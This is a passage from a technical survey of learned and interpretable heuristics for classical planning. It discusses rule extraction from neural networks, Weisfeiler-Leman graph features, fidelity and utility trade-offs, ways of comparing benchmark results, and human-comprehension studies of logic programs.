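If h is exact and the move lies on a shortest path, h_γ(s) equals 1 + γ · h_γ(s′), so the reward is 0 and the network has nothing to correct. If h is wrong, the network learns the difference.

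Gehring and colleagues tested the corrected heuristics with greedy best-first search and a limit of 100,000 evaluated states. The table shows how many of 250 problems the search solved, averaged over 20 training runs for the corrected heuristics. h^add sums the estimated costs of reaching each goal fact separately.

| Domain | h^add | h^add, corrected | h^FF | h^FF, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
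| Blocksworld | 126 | 186.6 | 87 | 104 |
| Ferry | 138 | 233.9 | 250 | 250 |
| Satellite | 249 | 233.3 | 222 | 163.2 |
| Logistics | 106 | 54.1 | 243 | 79.8 |

The correction helped a lot in Blocksworld and, with h^add, in Ferry. In Logistics, it ruined a good heuristic.

A neural logic machine's logical structure helps it generalise to larger problems, but it has no explicit rules that could be read to find out what went wrong in Logistics. An ordinary rule either fires or doesn't, whereas each entry in the network's internal tables is a number between 0 and 1, computed from a weighted sum. In a middle layer, an entry about two objects depends on at least 48 weighted inputs, because it draws on eight tables each for one, two and three arguments, with the two objects in both orders. Gehring and colleagues call these soft rules "continuous relaxations". Rounding the weights to get ordinary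 rules could change the heuristic's values.

Rules extracted from a more suitable network can still be unreadable. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) shows rules distilled from a network for Taxi, a small game about picking up and dropping off a passenger. One rule has about 70 conditions, nearly all of the form "not state 24". The network's input is only a state number, so the rule can't refer to the taxi or the passenger.

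### A network that narrows the search for rules

Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, used a network to find rules that remain readable. Their system, NUDGE, learns policies for simple video games. This is one of its rules, slightly simplified:

```
right(agent) :- type(X, agent), type(Y, key),
                not has_key(X), on_right(Y, X).
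```

The agent should go right if it has no key and there is a key to its right. NUDGE finds such rules in two stages. It starts with very general rules and repeatedly adds one condition at a time, keeping the candidates that agree best with a trained neural policy. The score of a rule R is

(1/N) · Σ over states s of π(s) · π_R(s),

where π(s) lists the network's probabilities for each action, π_R(s) lists those of a policy with R as its only rule, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. N measures how often R's conditions hold, which stops vague rules from scoring well just because they fire everywhere.

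In the second stage, NUDGE gives the selected rules random weights and trains the weights on the game's rewards. The final policy can therefore differ from the network that guided the search.

The guidance made the rule sets smaller and better. In the game 3Fishes, where the agent eats a smaller fish and avoids a bigger one, the smallest guided version used six rules. In Loot, where the agent collects keys and opens chests, it used eight. Without guidance, the system used 30 rules in 3Fishes and 40 in Loot, and it scored lower than both NUDGE and a neural policy.

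The agent's behavior depends on the rules' weights as well as the rules themselves. In Loot, NUDGE's average return fell from 5.66 to 0.51 when Delfosse and colleagues kept the rules but set all weights to 1, about the same as random play (0.57). Someone who understood every rule but didn't know the weights could still badly mispredict the agent.

Readable rules are easy to edit. In a variant of 3Fishes, the colour of a fish rather than its size determines whether it is dangerous. Delfosse and colleagues replaced the condition "is bigger" with "same colour" in the NUDGE agent's rules, and it scored 3.26 without retraining, while the neural policy scored −0.37. This comparison favours NUDGE, because only NUDGE was given the new rule. A variant of Loot with different chest colours is a fairer test, since neither agent was changed, and there NUDGE scored 5.63 and the network 0.83.

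As with Popper, a person has to supply the predicates. If the network relies on something those predicates can't express, NUDGE can't find a rule for it.

### Recent trees and formulas

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly distils policies or classifiers rather than heuristics. *LogicXGNN* (2025) presents a general method for extracting logical rules from graph neural networks, which researchers often use to learn planning heuristics. The rules explain which class a graph belongs to, so the method would need changes for a network that outputs a heuristic value.

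Some distilled policies are very short. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation of Neural A-life* (2026) reduces the neural policy of a simulated grazing animal to a formula that uses only the animal's age and the amount of grass to its left, ahead and to its right. The animal moves towards the most grass unless its age, suitably scaled, exceeds that amount. The formula differs from the network on only three of 512 random inputs. In all three, the network goes right, while the formula gives left twice and up once. The error count alone does little to show whether the errors are harmless, but an inspector could start by checking cases where the network goes right.

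Decision trees can represent more complicated policies, but they grow quickly. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled networks that control teams of five to seven simulated drones. Their trees matched the networks' actions 97.9% of the time, but each had about 1,800 internal nodes. Trees that used only the raw observations reached 78.2%, so much of the fidelity came from hand-designed features. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes parts of distilled trees to make them easier to read, but removing a split that affects the output can make the tree match the network less closely.

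The trees' 1,800 nodes are probably too many for anyone to read, but a program can check them. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for a verification program, which calculated a collision probability of 0.3%, below their limit of 1%. Because this result applies to the model and not the networks, they also ran the original networks in simulation. The safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that the networks are also below the limit, although it comes from sampling rather than a formal check.

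### What 98% fidelity can miss

The main objection to extracted rules is that they may match a network in almost every state but not where the network fails. Suppose a small problem has 1,000 states, and the network gives the correct value in all of them except state A, where it gives 9 instead of 4. The extracted rules give 4 in A, one less than the network in 19 other states, and the same value as the network in the remaining 980. Fidelity is then 98%, even though the rules do not reproduce the network's only error.

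The start state has two successors, A and B, and each move costs 1:

| Successor | True cost-to-go | Rules | Network | f with rules | f with network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

A* finds the path through A, at a cost of 5, when it uses the rules, but with the network it reaches the goal through B at a cost of 7 without ever expanding A. The rules never overestimate, so an inspector could prove them admissible without learning anything about the network's value for A.

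Higher fidelity doesn't remove the problem. If the network had one such state among a million, and the rules matched the network on all the others, fidelity would be 99.9999%, but a random test of 1,000 states would almost certainly miss that state. Fidelity on random scrambles may also differ from fidelity on the states that a search reaches.

Fidelity is also harder to test for heuristic estimates than for actions. A network might return 7.8 where a rule returns 8, so requiring exact agreement is too strict. But a test that accepts differences of up to half a move ignores overestimates of that size. DeepCubeA overestimated by only 0.24 moves on average on Rubik's Cube, so such a test could miss many of its errors and still rate the rules as perfectly faithful.

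Disagreements between the network and the rules are still useful for finding errors. If the rules are admissible in every state, the network can overestimate only where its value is higher than theirs. In the example, an inspector would check only 20 states instead of 1,000. Finding those states requires comparing the network with the rules in every state, or using a solver that can search for disagreements.

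Explanations of a single heuristic value can differ from one another. Krutský (2024), in *Interpretable Symmetry-Aware Deep Learning for Planning*, applied GNNExplainer, which looks for the parts of a graph that most affect a network's output, to a heuristic for the Rubik's Cube. For the same cube, one turn away from solved, one explanation mostly highlighted stickers that the turn had moved, while another mixed them with stickers that had stayed in place. Krutský prefers to build the cube's symmetries into the network, so that equivalent cubes always get the same value. This guarantees one property of the heuristic without an extracted explanation, but the heuristic can still overestimate.

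### Replacing the network with the rules

One reply to the objection is to use the rules instead of the network. The rules then only have to work well, whether or not they match the network. NUDGE does this in its second stage, and Panta and colleagues do it from the start, partly because extracting knowledge from neural heuristics has proved difficult. Their 8-puzzle programs can be judged by how well A* searches with them, without comparing them with a network.

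Replacing the network with the extracted rules works only if the rules perform well enough. The rules can still be wrong, as the counterexamples to the printed 8-puzzle programs show. But any error an inspector finds in them is an error in the heuristic that the search uses, and the inspector can repair it there.

When someone has to judge a network already in use and can't replace it, a local explanation can be more practical than rules for the whole domain. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan and colleagues (2022) build partial symbolic models around a particular decision, using concepts that the user supplies, to explain why the system chose one course of action over another. They tested this on variants of Sokoban and on an Atari game. Such a model approximates the task only locally, so a good answer about one decision is no evidence about distant states.

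If the rules are admissible but the network is better informed, A* could use both by computing f from the rules and using the network to break ties. A* can expand any of the states that share the smallest f without losing its optimality guarantee, so a bad estimate from the network could waste time but not lengthen the path. Taking the smaller of the two heuristic values would also be safe, but it would be pointless because the result could never exceed the value from the rules.

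## What each representation can express and what it costs to run

If two states look identical in a heuristic's representation, the heuristic gives them the same value, however long it is trained. Rules, networks and formulas all fail to distinguish some states, though not the same ones. A richer representation can distinguish more states, but it usually takes longer to evaluate, so the search examines fewer states before time runs out.

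### From a planning state to a coloured graph

Many learned planning heuristics begin by turning the state into a graph. *Return to Tradition* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2024) introduced a graph with a node for every object, every fact that is true in the state and every goal fact. Edges link each fact to its objects, and each edge is labelled with the object's position in the fact. All objects start with the same colour. A fact's colour encodes its predicate and whether the fact is an achieved goal, an unachieved goal or true but not a goal.

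Take the Blocksworld state that misled R1's heuristic. Block A is on B, both B and C are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Apart from the facts about clear blocks and the arm, the graph has three object nodes and these fact nodes:

| Fact node | Starting colour | Linked objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| on(A, B) | "on", achieved goal | A (position 1), B (position 2) |
| on(B, C) | "on", unachieved goal | B (position 1), C (position 2) |
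| ontable(B) | "ontable", not a goal | B (position 1) |
| ontable(C) | "ontable", not a goal | C (position 1) |

The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) algorithm then recolours the nodes in rounds. In each round, two nodes get the same new colour if and only if their old colours match and their neighbours' colours and edge labels match. The WL features of a state are the number of times each colour occurs across all rounds.

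After one round, the colour of B means roughly "a block on the table that has the right block on top but still has to move onto another block". R1's code had no such feature. Adding 2 for each block of this colour would raise the code's value from 4 to the correct 6.

Information travels along one edge per round, and neighbouring blocks in a tower are two edges apart. With four rounds, a block's colour therefore depends only on blocks up to two places away. Suppose p correctly stacked blocks sit on a block that has to move, and q correctly stacked blocks sit on a block that can stay. Removing and replacing each of the p blocks takes four actions. If p and q are both large, swapping the two numbers leaves every colour count the same but changes the number of actions needed by 4 · |p − q|. Chen and colleagues attribute poor results in domains where vehicles must find routes across a map to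 the same limit.

### A ring and two triangles

Some graphs remain indistinguishable after any number of rounds. The usual example compares a ring of six nodes with two separate triangles, where all nodes start with colour 0:

| Round | Each node in the ring | Each node in the triangles | Count in both graphs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | colour 0 | colour 0 | 6 of colour 0 |
| 1 | colour 0, neighbours 0 and 0 | colour 0, neighbours 0 and 0 | 6 of colour 1 |
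| 2 | colour 1, neighbours 1 and 1 | colour 1, neighbours 1 and 1 | 6 of colour 2 |

Every node has two neighbours of its own colour, so further rounds change nothing. But if the nodes are towns and the edges are roads, a lorry can reach all six towns in the ring and only three in the other graph.

Ordinary message-passing graph neural networks have the same limitation. They store a list of numbers at each node and repeatedly update it from the neighbours' lists, so nodes whose WL colours match in every round also end up with the same numbers. Chen and colleagues adapted this known result to graphs with labelled edges. They also proved the converse, that if WL features distinguish two planning tasks, some network can do so too.

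WL colouring makes exactly the distinctions that first-order formulas can make with only two variables and counting phrases such as "at least three". A formula can reuse its variables, as in "x has a neighbour y, and y has at least two neighbours x", but describing a triangle takes three variables at once because its three nodes are all linked to each other.

The blind spot can prevent a network from distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. An example by Chen and colleagues has two objects, a and b, and one action, which makes W(x, y) true if Q(x, y) is true. The goal is W(a, b) and W(b, a). It can be reached in two actions from Q(a, b) and Q(b, a), but it can't be reached from Q(a, a) and Q(b, b). In both graphs, each object is the first argument of one Q fact and the second argument of one Q fact, so all colour counts are equal and a network would have to give both tasks the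 same value.

### Where the limit matters

The same problem arises in Satellite, a standard planning domain in which satellites photograph stars. Suppose satellite 1 points at star 1 and has an infrared camera, satellite 2 points at star 2 and has an X-ray camera, and both cameras are ready. If the goal is an infrared image of star 1 and an X-ray image of star 2, two actions are enough. If the goal is instead an X-ray image of star 1 and an infrared image of star 2, both satellites have to turn first, so the plan needs four actions.

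WL features miss this because their counts are the same for both goals, as with the triangles and the ring. Links run from a satellite to its camera, then to the kind of image it takes, the star that needs that image, and the satellite pointing at that star. These links form two loops of four objects in the easy goal and one loop of eight in the harder goal.

*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026) lists Satellite, Rovers, Grid and Logistics as domains that need more than two-variable logic. One remedy is to colour pairs of nodes instead of single nodes. An efficient version of this by Chen and colleagues solved only 19 of 90 Satellite problems on average, compared with 46 for the same type of model with single-node colours. A version that coloured triples ran out of memory.

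Aichmüller and colleagues instead use a lookahead search from the current state, which keeps a state only if it contains a fact that was false in every state generated so far. To keep the search small, this test replaces all but one object in each non-goal fact with its type. A network then chooses which of the kept states to jump to, and the process repeats. In the satellite example, turning and taking the picture can both happen within one jump, so the network only has to recognise that a goal has been achieved.

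This policy solved 88 of 90 problems in Satellite and 67 of 90 in Rovers. The paper's text describes Satellite as fully solved, but its results table lists 88. A policy trained by the same method to choose single actions solved 51 in Satellite and 27 in Rovers. The network still cannot make some distinctions, but the lookahead makes them less important.

### Counting objects with description logic

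Description logic offers another way to build features. Each formula, or concept, picks out a set of objects, and the size of the set is the feature's value. Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, give three concepts for a Blocksworld goal that requires block A to be clear:

- clear_g: the block that has to be clear, which is A
- ∃on.⊤: all blocks that rest on another block
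- ∃on⁺.clear_g: all blocks anywhere above A

The plus sign means any number of "on" steps, so the last concept works for towers of any height. WL features with a fixed number of rounds cannot do this.

Bonet and Geffner say that description-logic grammars are also limited to two variables, but Chen and colleagues show that neither description-logic features nor graph features are strictly stronger. Description logic can count the objects whose Q partners are exactly the W partners that the goal requires. In the example with a and b, this count is 2 for the solvable task and 0 for the other. The condition uses only two variables, x and y, but Q(x, y) and W(x, y) are also nodes in the graph, so a formula about the graph has to track more than two nodes.

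Facts with three arguments cause trouble for description logic, which only handles pairs. In a variant of an example by Chen and colleagues, these two states contain the same pairs in positions 1 and 2, positions 1 and 3, and positions 2 and 3:

```
P(a,a,a)  P(a,b,b)  P(b,a,b)  P(b,b,a)
P(a,a,b)  P(a,b,a)  P(b,a,a)  P(b,b,b)
```

If the goal is P(a, a, b), only the second state satisfies it, but every description-logic feature has the same value in both states. WL features distinguish them because only the second state's graph contains an achieved goal.

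Generalised potential heuristics turn such counts into a number for the search. Francès, Corrêa and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning*, define them as weighted sums of counts that lead a greedy search to the goal in polynomial time in every instance of a domain. Two features from Bonet and Geffner's Blocksworld policy are enough for an example. Let n be the number of blocks above A, and let H be 1 if the arm holds a block and 0 otherwise. Then take

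h = 2n + H.

If the arm is empty, picking up the top block above A lowers n by 1 and raises H by 1, so h falls by 1. If the arm holds a block, putting it on the table lowers h by 1. So a search that always moves to a state with a smaller h clears A, however many blocks are above it. While blocks remain above A, h is 1 too high, because the arm doesn't have to put down the last block. The heuristic is therefore inadmissible, but subtracting 1 in those states makes it exact.

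Francès and colleagues give a similar proof for their Spanner heuristic by checking each possible situation. Exact values are harder to get than good guidance. In *An Empirical Study of Perfect Potential Heuristics*, Correa and Pommerening (2019) found that perfect potential heuristics, which give exact values, may be hard to find even for simple tasks.

The learner must also choose among a large pool of candidate features. Earlier symbolic methods could handle a few hundred, while Bonet and Geffner's handles hundreds of thousands. A person still sets the maximum complexity of the candidates, so the learner cannot find a heuristic that needs a more complex feature.

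### Recursion, rule length and missing predicates

Logic programs have no two-variable limit. One rule finds the triangles in the road example, and two more define "above" for towers of any height:

```
triangle(X, Y, Z) :- road(X, Y), road(Y, Z), road(Z, X).

above(X, Y) :- on(X, Y).
above(X, Y) :- on(X, Z), above(Z, Y).
```

The last rule is recursive because "above" appears on both sides. Without recursion, a rule that uses only "on" needs one condition for each level of the tower. A rule with six conditions, the most in any printed 8-puzzle rule, couldn't connect two blocks that are seven levels apart. Knowing what logic programs can express in principle therefore doesn't help much in predicting what a learner will return under a given length limit.

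Raising the limit greatly enlarges the learner's search. A person can instead supply "above" as background knowledge, so that one condition replaces many. But if two states match on every supplied predicate, every program gives the same answer for both, whatever its length. Without a predicate for which camera takes which kind of image, no rule could distinguish the two satellite goals.

WL features can lack information in the same way. *Leveraging Action Relational Structures for Integrated Learning and Planning* (Wang and Trevizan, 2025) points out that the original WL system ignores all facts that no action can change, such as which camera is on which satellite in Satellite. But including these facts doesn't always help, because it makes the graph larger and the heuristic slower.

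Both approaches have difficulty with numbers. A rule needs a comparison with a suitable constant, like the 90% threshold in the rocksample rules. If a colouring treated each number as a colour, 3 and 4 would be no more alike than 3 and 400. In *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning*, Chen and Thiébaux (2024) therefore keep numbers out of the colours and add a second feature for each colour, which pools the numbers at its nodes, for example by adding them up. In Blocksworld with limited room in each tower, such a feature can give the total remaining capacity.

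Their best single model solved 445 of 720 numeric problems within five minutes each, compared with 369 for the best conventional planner and 326 for the best graph network. About half of its lead over the conventional planner comes from Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches.

Images are a bigger obstacle. Chen and Thiébaux acknowledge that their approach requires a symbolic description of the problem, and the rule learners require one too. The Sokoban network described earlier took a picture of the board as input. Learning rules from the same picture would first require a program that turns pixels into facts, and errors in those facts could make correct rules give wrong values.

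### Training WL-GOOSE

WL-GOOSE, the system by Chen and colleagues, falls between a neural network and a short list of rules. It computes WL features automatically, as a network would, but then combines them in a simple weighted sum. Training takes three steps:

1. The optimal planner Scorpion solves up to 99 small instances of a domain, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.
2. WL colouring runs for four rounds on every state along these plans. Each colour that occurs becomes a feature, and the remaining cost of the plan becomes the target.
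3. Support vector regression or Gaussian process regression finds weights w for the colour counts c, so that h(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ · cᵢ(s) comes close to the targets.

Finding the weights took 0.2 seconds on average with support vectors and 3.8 seconds with a Gaussian process. Training graph networks on the same graphs took 77 to 100 seconds, even with a GPU.

The test problems come from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, which has ten domains with 90 problems each. Each heuristic in the table guided a greedy best-first search with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. LAMA, a strong conventional planner, combines several heuristics and other search techniques.

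| Domain | WL-GOOSE (Gaussian process) | Best graph network | h^FF | LAMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 75 | 63.0 | 28 | 61 |
| Spanner | 73 | 46.4 | 30 | 30 |
| Satellite | 53 | 31.0 | 65 | 89 |
| Transport | 29 | 32.4 | 41 | 66 |
| All ten domains | 502 | 413.2 | 430 | 557 |

WL-GOOSE beat the graph networks although it ran on a single processor core and they ran on graphics processors. A network can in theory distinguish the same tasks, so the advantage must come from learning and speed. Compared with LAMA, WL-GOOSE did well in Blocksworld and Spanner but far worse in Satellite and Transport, where its features miss important distinctions.

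### Can anyone read 10,444 features?

A person can work out what each WL feature means by tracing its colour back through the rounds. Chen and colleagues do this for Blocksworld, where the model has 10,444 features. One feature counts the blocks that are correctly on the table and correctly underneath another block. Three others had the same value in every training state, and the four weights add up to −1.76. No other group of equivalent features has a larger total weight. The negative sign makes sense because these blocks don't have to move.

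A move's effect on h is the sum of all the weighted changes it causes, so putting one more block in this position does not necessarily lower h by 1.76. The move also changes the colours of the facts involved and of other nearby objects, and each of those colours has its own weight.

Features with different meanings can also have equal counts in training. Chen and colleagues imagine a training set in which every block that is correctly on the table also has the correct block above it. The features "correctly on the table" and "correctly on the table with the right block above" would then have identical counts, so the data could not be used to determine which feature should get the weight, even though the counts could differ on a larger problem.

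Explaining a single value is easier. With four rounds, each node gets five colours, including its starting colour. A state with ten blocks has about 40 nodes, so at most about 200 of the 10,444 features can be above zero. A program could sort these by their contribution to h and print the largest. A person might follow that list, but could hardly predict the value of a new state from thousands of weights. The Miconic and Sokoban models, with 108 and 110 features, are small enough to read in full, while the Rovers model has more than 23,000.

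A list of contributions also omits what the model ignores. If a larger problem produces colours that never occurred in training, WL-GOOSE drops them without warning. The method of Barral and colleagues also ignores new colours, but its cost partitioning prevents overestimates whatever the features are, a safeguard WL-GOOSE lacks.

The Gaussian process returns an uncertainty along with each estimate, which can warn of possible errors. For the start states of solved problems, the correlation between this uncertainty and the actual error ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across nine domains. Problem size probably explains part of this, since larger problems tend to have both larger errors and more uncertainty. Among the easy problems alone, the correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.93. An inspector short of time could still start with the most uncertain states.

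### A million runs in favour of small models

Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, tested 1,152 configurations of such models on the 900 competition problems. The best configuration used plain WL colouring with a single round and removed redundant or rare features. It also recorded only which colours occur among a node's neighbours, not how often, so an object with six neighbours of one colour gets the same colour as an otherwise identical training object with five.

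| Choice | Most problems solved by one configuration |
| --- | --- |
| Plain WL, 1 round | 447 |
| Plain WL, 2 rounds | 421 |
| Plain WL, 4 rounds | 410 |
| Plain WL, 8 rounds | 400 |
| WL repeated with each node marked in turn | 314 |
| Colours for pairs of nodes | 285 |
| Original WL-GOOSE settings | 398 |

The more expressive variants at the bottom of the table did worst. The one-minute limit per problem favours fast heuristics, so the ranking might change with more time. But colouring pairs also did worse than plain WL in the earlier 30-minute tests, solving 328 problems compared with plain WL's 491 with the same type of model.

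This helps readability. After one round, an object's colour describes only the facts about that object, so one sentence can explain it. The Blocksworld feature about correctly placed blocks needs only one round.

However, Chen found no strong correlation between a model's coverage and how well it fitted the training data, how long it took to train or how many features it had, so someone choosing between models has to run searches with them.

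The best configuration also learned to rank states instead of learning their costs. In Chen and Thiébaux's version of this approach, each state on a training plan should have a lower value than the state before it, and no higher value than the alternatives the plan passed over. Because the values only have to put states in the right order, comparing them with h* reveals little about how well the model works. The same was true of the map formulas, whose values were hundreds of times too high.

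### When a rule costs more than it saves

Researchers met this trade-off between knowledge and speed long before WL features. In the 1980s, the planning system PRODIGY learned search rules by explaining why earlier decisions had succeeded or failed. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, pointed out that such rules help only if their total benefit exceeds the total cost of testing whether they apply. This is the utility problem. For a single rule, the condition is

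(average saving when it applies) · (how often it applies) > (average cost of testing it).

A correct rule can still make the search slower. Suppose a new rule cuts the number of expansions by 5% but adds 8% to the time for each one. The search then takes 0.95 · 1.08 = 1.026 times as long as before. The 8-puzzle programs with the longest training came close to this outcome because their slow rules used up most of the time they saved.

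The balance can also change with problem size. The largest Blocksworld training instance has 29 blocks, so a rule with three block variables has up to 29³ = 24,389 combinations to check. The largest test instance has 488 blocks, which raises the maximum to about 116 million. Good indexing avoids many of these checks, but a rule worth evaluating in training may still be too slow on larger instances. The time for a round of WL colouring grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges.

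One answer is to measure each rule and keep only those whose benefits outweigh the computation they require. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, describes how PRODIGY evaluated both for the rules it learned. Another is to limit the computation in advance. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* traces the computationally demanding rules of a different system, Soar, to information lost during learning. A modified algorithm ensures that using a rule never takes more computation than the problem solving it replaces.

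Neural networks face the same trade-off. Chen and Thiébaux found that, on ordinary processors, graph networks took at least ten times as long per state as their WL models and did not consistently reduce the number of expansions. A fast heuristic can solve more problems even if it guides the search less well. In Sokoban, WL-GOOSE expanded more states than h^FF but solved 38 problems to h^FF's 36.

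Wang and Trevizan changed the search to make slow heuristics more useful. Their planner, LazyLifted, first chooses a type of action and then fills in its objects one at a time, so it can reject a whole group of actions after one evaluation. On five domains with very many possible actions, its best version solved 329 of 450 problems, while LAMA solved 231 and WL-GOOSE 198. On the competition domains, the new search did worse than an ordinary search using the same learned heuristics.

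### Comparing published results

A fair comparison of two learned heuristics would follow these rules:

1. Use the same search algorithm. If a heuristic needs a special search, test the others with it too.
2. Set the same time and memory limits. The usual competition budget, as *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) describes it, is 30 minutes and 8 GB per problem.
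3. Train on the same instances and plans, and report the training time. Choose the final model on separate validation problems.
4. Run everything on the same hardware, or report results with and without graphics processors.
5. Report expansions and time per expansion as well as coverage, so that readers can tell good guidance from fast code.
6. Keep planners that must return optimal plans separate from those that may return any plan.

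Wang and Trevizan come closest. They ran all planners on one cluster with the usual limits, took their training plans for the competition domains from the earlier WL-GOOSE study, and reported the strongest of several WL-GOOSE configurations they tried. They also tested each of their new heuristics with both kinds of search.

All results below are for the 900 competition problems. Only results with the same letter can be compared, subject to the caution in the last column.

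| Group | Source | Heuristic or policy | Solved | Limit per problem | Caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Chen and colleagues | WL-GOOSE | 502 | 30 min | |
| A | | h^FF | 430 | 30 min | |
| A | | Best graph network | 413.2 | 30 min | graphics processor |
| A | | LAMA | 557 | 30 min | several heuristics |
| B | Wang and Trevizan | Best new heuristic, ordinary search | 540 | 30 min | |
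| B | | WL-GOOSE, new implementation | 516 | 30 min | |
| B | | h^FF | 367 | 30 min | |
| B | | LAMA | 558 | 30 min | several heuristics |
| C | Chen | Best WL configuration | 447 | 1 min | chosen on the test problems |
| D | Aichmüller and colleagues | Lookahead policy | 668 | 60 min | best of five models on the test problems |
| D | | LAMA | 586 | 60 min | 90 GB of memory |
| E | Pereira and colleagues | LeanPlan | 281 | 5 min | optimal plans only |

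The baselines show how much the test conditions matter. LAMA solved 557 and 558 problems in the two studies with the usual limits, but 586 with twice the time and over ten times the memory. h^FF solved 430 problems in one planner but 367 in another, a difference almost as large as WL-GOOSE's lead over h^FF in group A.

The extra time probably doesn't explain the lookahead policy's lead over LAMA, because the lead is large and LAMA also had an hour. But its lead over WL-GOOSE's 502, which the same paper quotes from the earlier study, combines the effects of a better method, twice the time and choosing the best of five models.

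Figures copied from another study can be even more misleading. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) compares its graph network with WL features. The WL percentages match the best result for each domain in Chen's one-minute study, and those results could come from different configurations. They add up to 513 solved problems, but no single configuration solved more than 447. The graph network had up to an hour or 10,000 expansions per problem.

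Another comparison in that paper is more useful because it tests one network in two ways. The network solved about 559 problems as a policy that takes the best-looking action, but only about 423 as a heuristic for weighted A*. According to the paper, the network compares the actions in one state well, but its values for different states are poorly calibrated on large problems. Search still helped in Sokoban, where coverage rose from 14% to 32%.

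None of these comparisons includes a heuristic from inductive logic programming. The 8-puzzle programs work for one board and one goal, while the competition requires a heuristic for a whole domain. A direct test would need a rule learner that trains on the same small instances and produces rules that don't refer to particular objects.

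## Testing whether people understand the rules

Cropper and Dumančić write that people can easily read logic programs because logic resembles natural language. This claim is about the notation rather than any particular program. For example, someone can read every word of an 8-puzzle rule containing `is_distinct` and still be wrong about when the rule fires, because the predicate works in only one direction.

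Better evidence comes from testing what readers can do with a program, such as predicting its output, applying it to new cases or finding a planted error. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. A person who traces the rules mechanically may predict every value correctly without noticing that some are too high, because noticing this also takes knowledge of the puzzle.

### A reading test for logic programs

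In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) modelled their test on school reading comprehension exercises. They define a program's comprehensibility relative to a group of people, as the average accuracy with which those people classify new, randomly chosen cases after studying the program briefly and without looking at it again.

Their first experiment tested 78 cognitive science students who had taken a Prolog course. Each student saw a family tree and four programs, each defining a relation with the uninformative name p. The rules used the words "father" and "mother" for some students and meaningless names for others. For each program, the students answered seven questions about who stands in the relation to whom, and suggested a name for p. Some versions used an extra predicate for "parent", which shortens the longer programs. The averages in the last column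 are calculated from the published group means.

| Relation | Rules without "parent" | Rules with "parent" | Students who named it correctly | Average score, out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4.2 |

A program's length was a poor guide to its difficulty. The students did best on great-grandparent, which takes eight rules without the extra predicate, and worst on ancestor, which is shorter but recursive. They always saw ancestor last, so fatigue may have contributed. Shortening the great-grandparent program made at most a marginal difference (p = 0.09), and only for students who saw meaningless names and had to answer the questions before naming the relation.

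The paper also contains an unintended example of a readable program that is wrong. Its short version of "grandfather" has two rules that define a parent as a father or a mother, and this main rule, shown here with clearer names:

```
grandfather(A, C) :- parent(A, B), father(B, C).
```

As printed, the program defines a grandfather as either parent of a person's father. In the paper's family tree, this makes Matilda a grandfather of Harry but does not make Jake a grandfather of Ted, although Jake is the father of Ted's mother. The conditions should be `father(A, B), parent(B, C)`. The mistake was published even though the program has only three rules and uses familiar predicates. If the students saw this version, the mistake may help explain why so few of them named the relation correctly.

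### Ultra-strong machine learning

People may find a program easy to apply and still learn nothing from it that they couldn't have worked out from the examples. In 1988, the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner's predictions improve with more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner teaches its result to people, who then perform better than if they had studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the last standard makes explanation an empirical question.

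Muggleton and colleagues tested this standard on 43 students with a good background in Prolog. They disguised the grandparent relation as a rule of an invented chemistry so that nobody could recognise it. One group of 22 tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After they saw four rules learned by the ILP system Metagol, their average rose to 5.24. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules without first studying the examples, averaged 4.33.

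The second group matters because the first may have improved partly through practice. But the score of 1.76 may understate what students learned from the examples. Guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would have earned 2.5 points on average, so many students presumably left answers blank or chose "don't know". The rules may have made students more willing to answer as well as better informed.

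### When an explanation helps or harms

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the effect of an explanation as

(average accuracy with examples and explanation) − (average accuracy with examples only).

A result is positive if the explanation helped and negative if it did harm. The experiment tested explanations of noughts and crosses, disguised as a game about capturing islands and resources so that players could not rely on experience. An ILP system had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule, for example, recommends a move that leaves the player with two open pairs and the opponent with none. An open pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty.

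The players saw text and pictures based on these rules, with some adjustments by hand, so the experiment did not test the raw notation. Ninety people were recruited online, and the main analysis covered 58 with average scores on a first test. Half of them saw explanations during training.

- In positions with a win in one move, the explanations made no clear difference.
- In positions with a win in two moves, people with explanations did better than the control group (p = 0.028).
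- In positions with a win in three moves, the scores of people with explanations fell (p = 0.005). It is unclear whether this compares them with the control group or with their own earlier scores.

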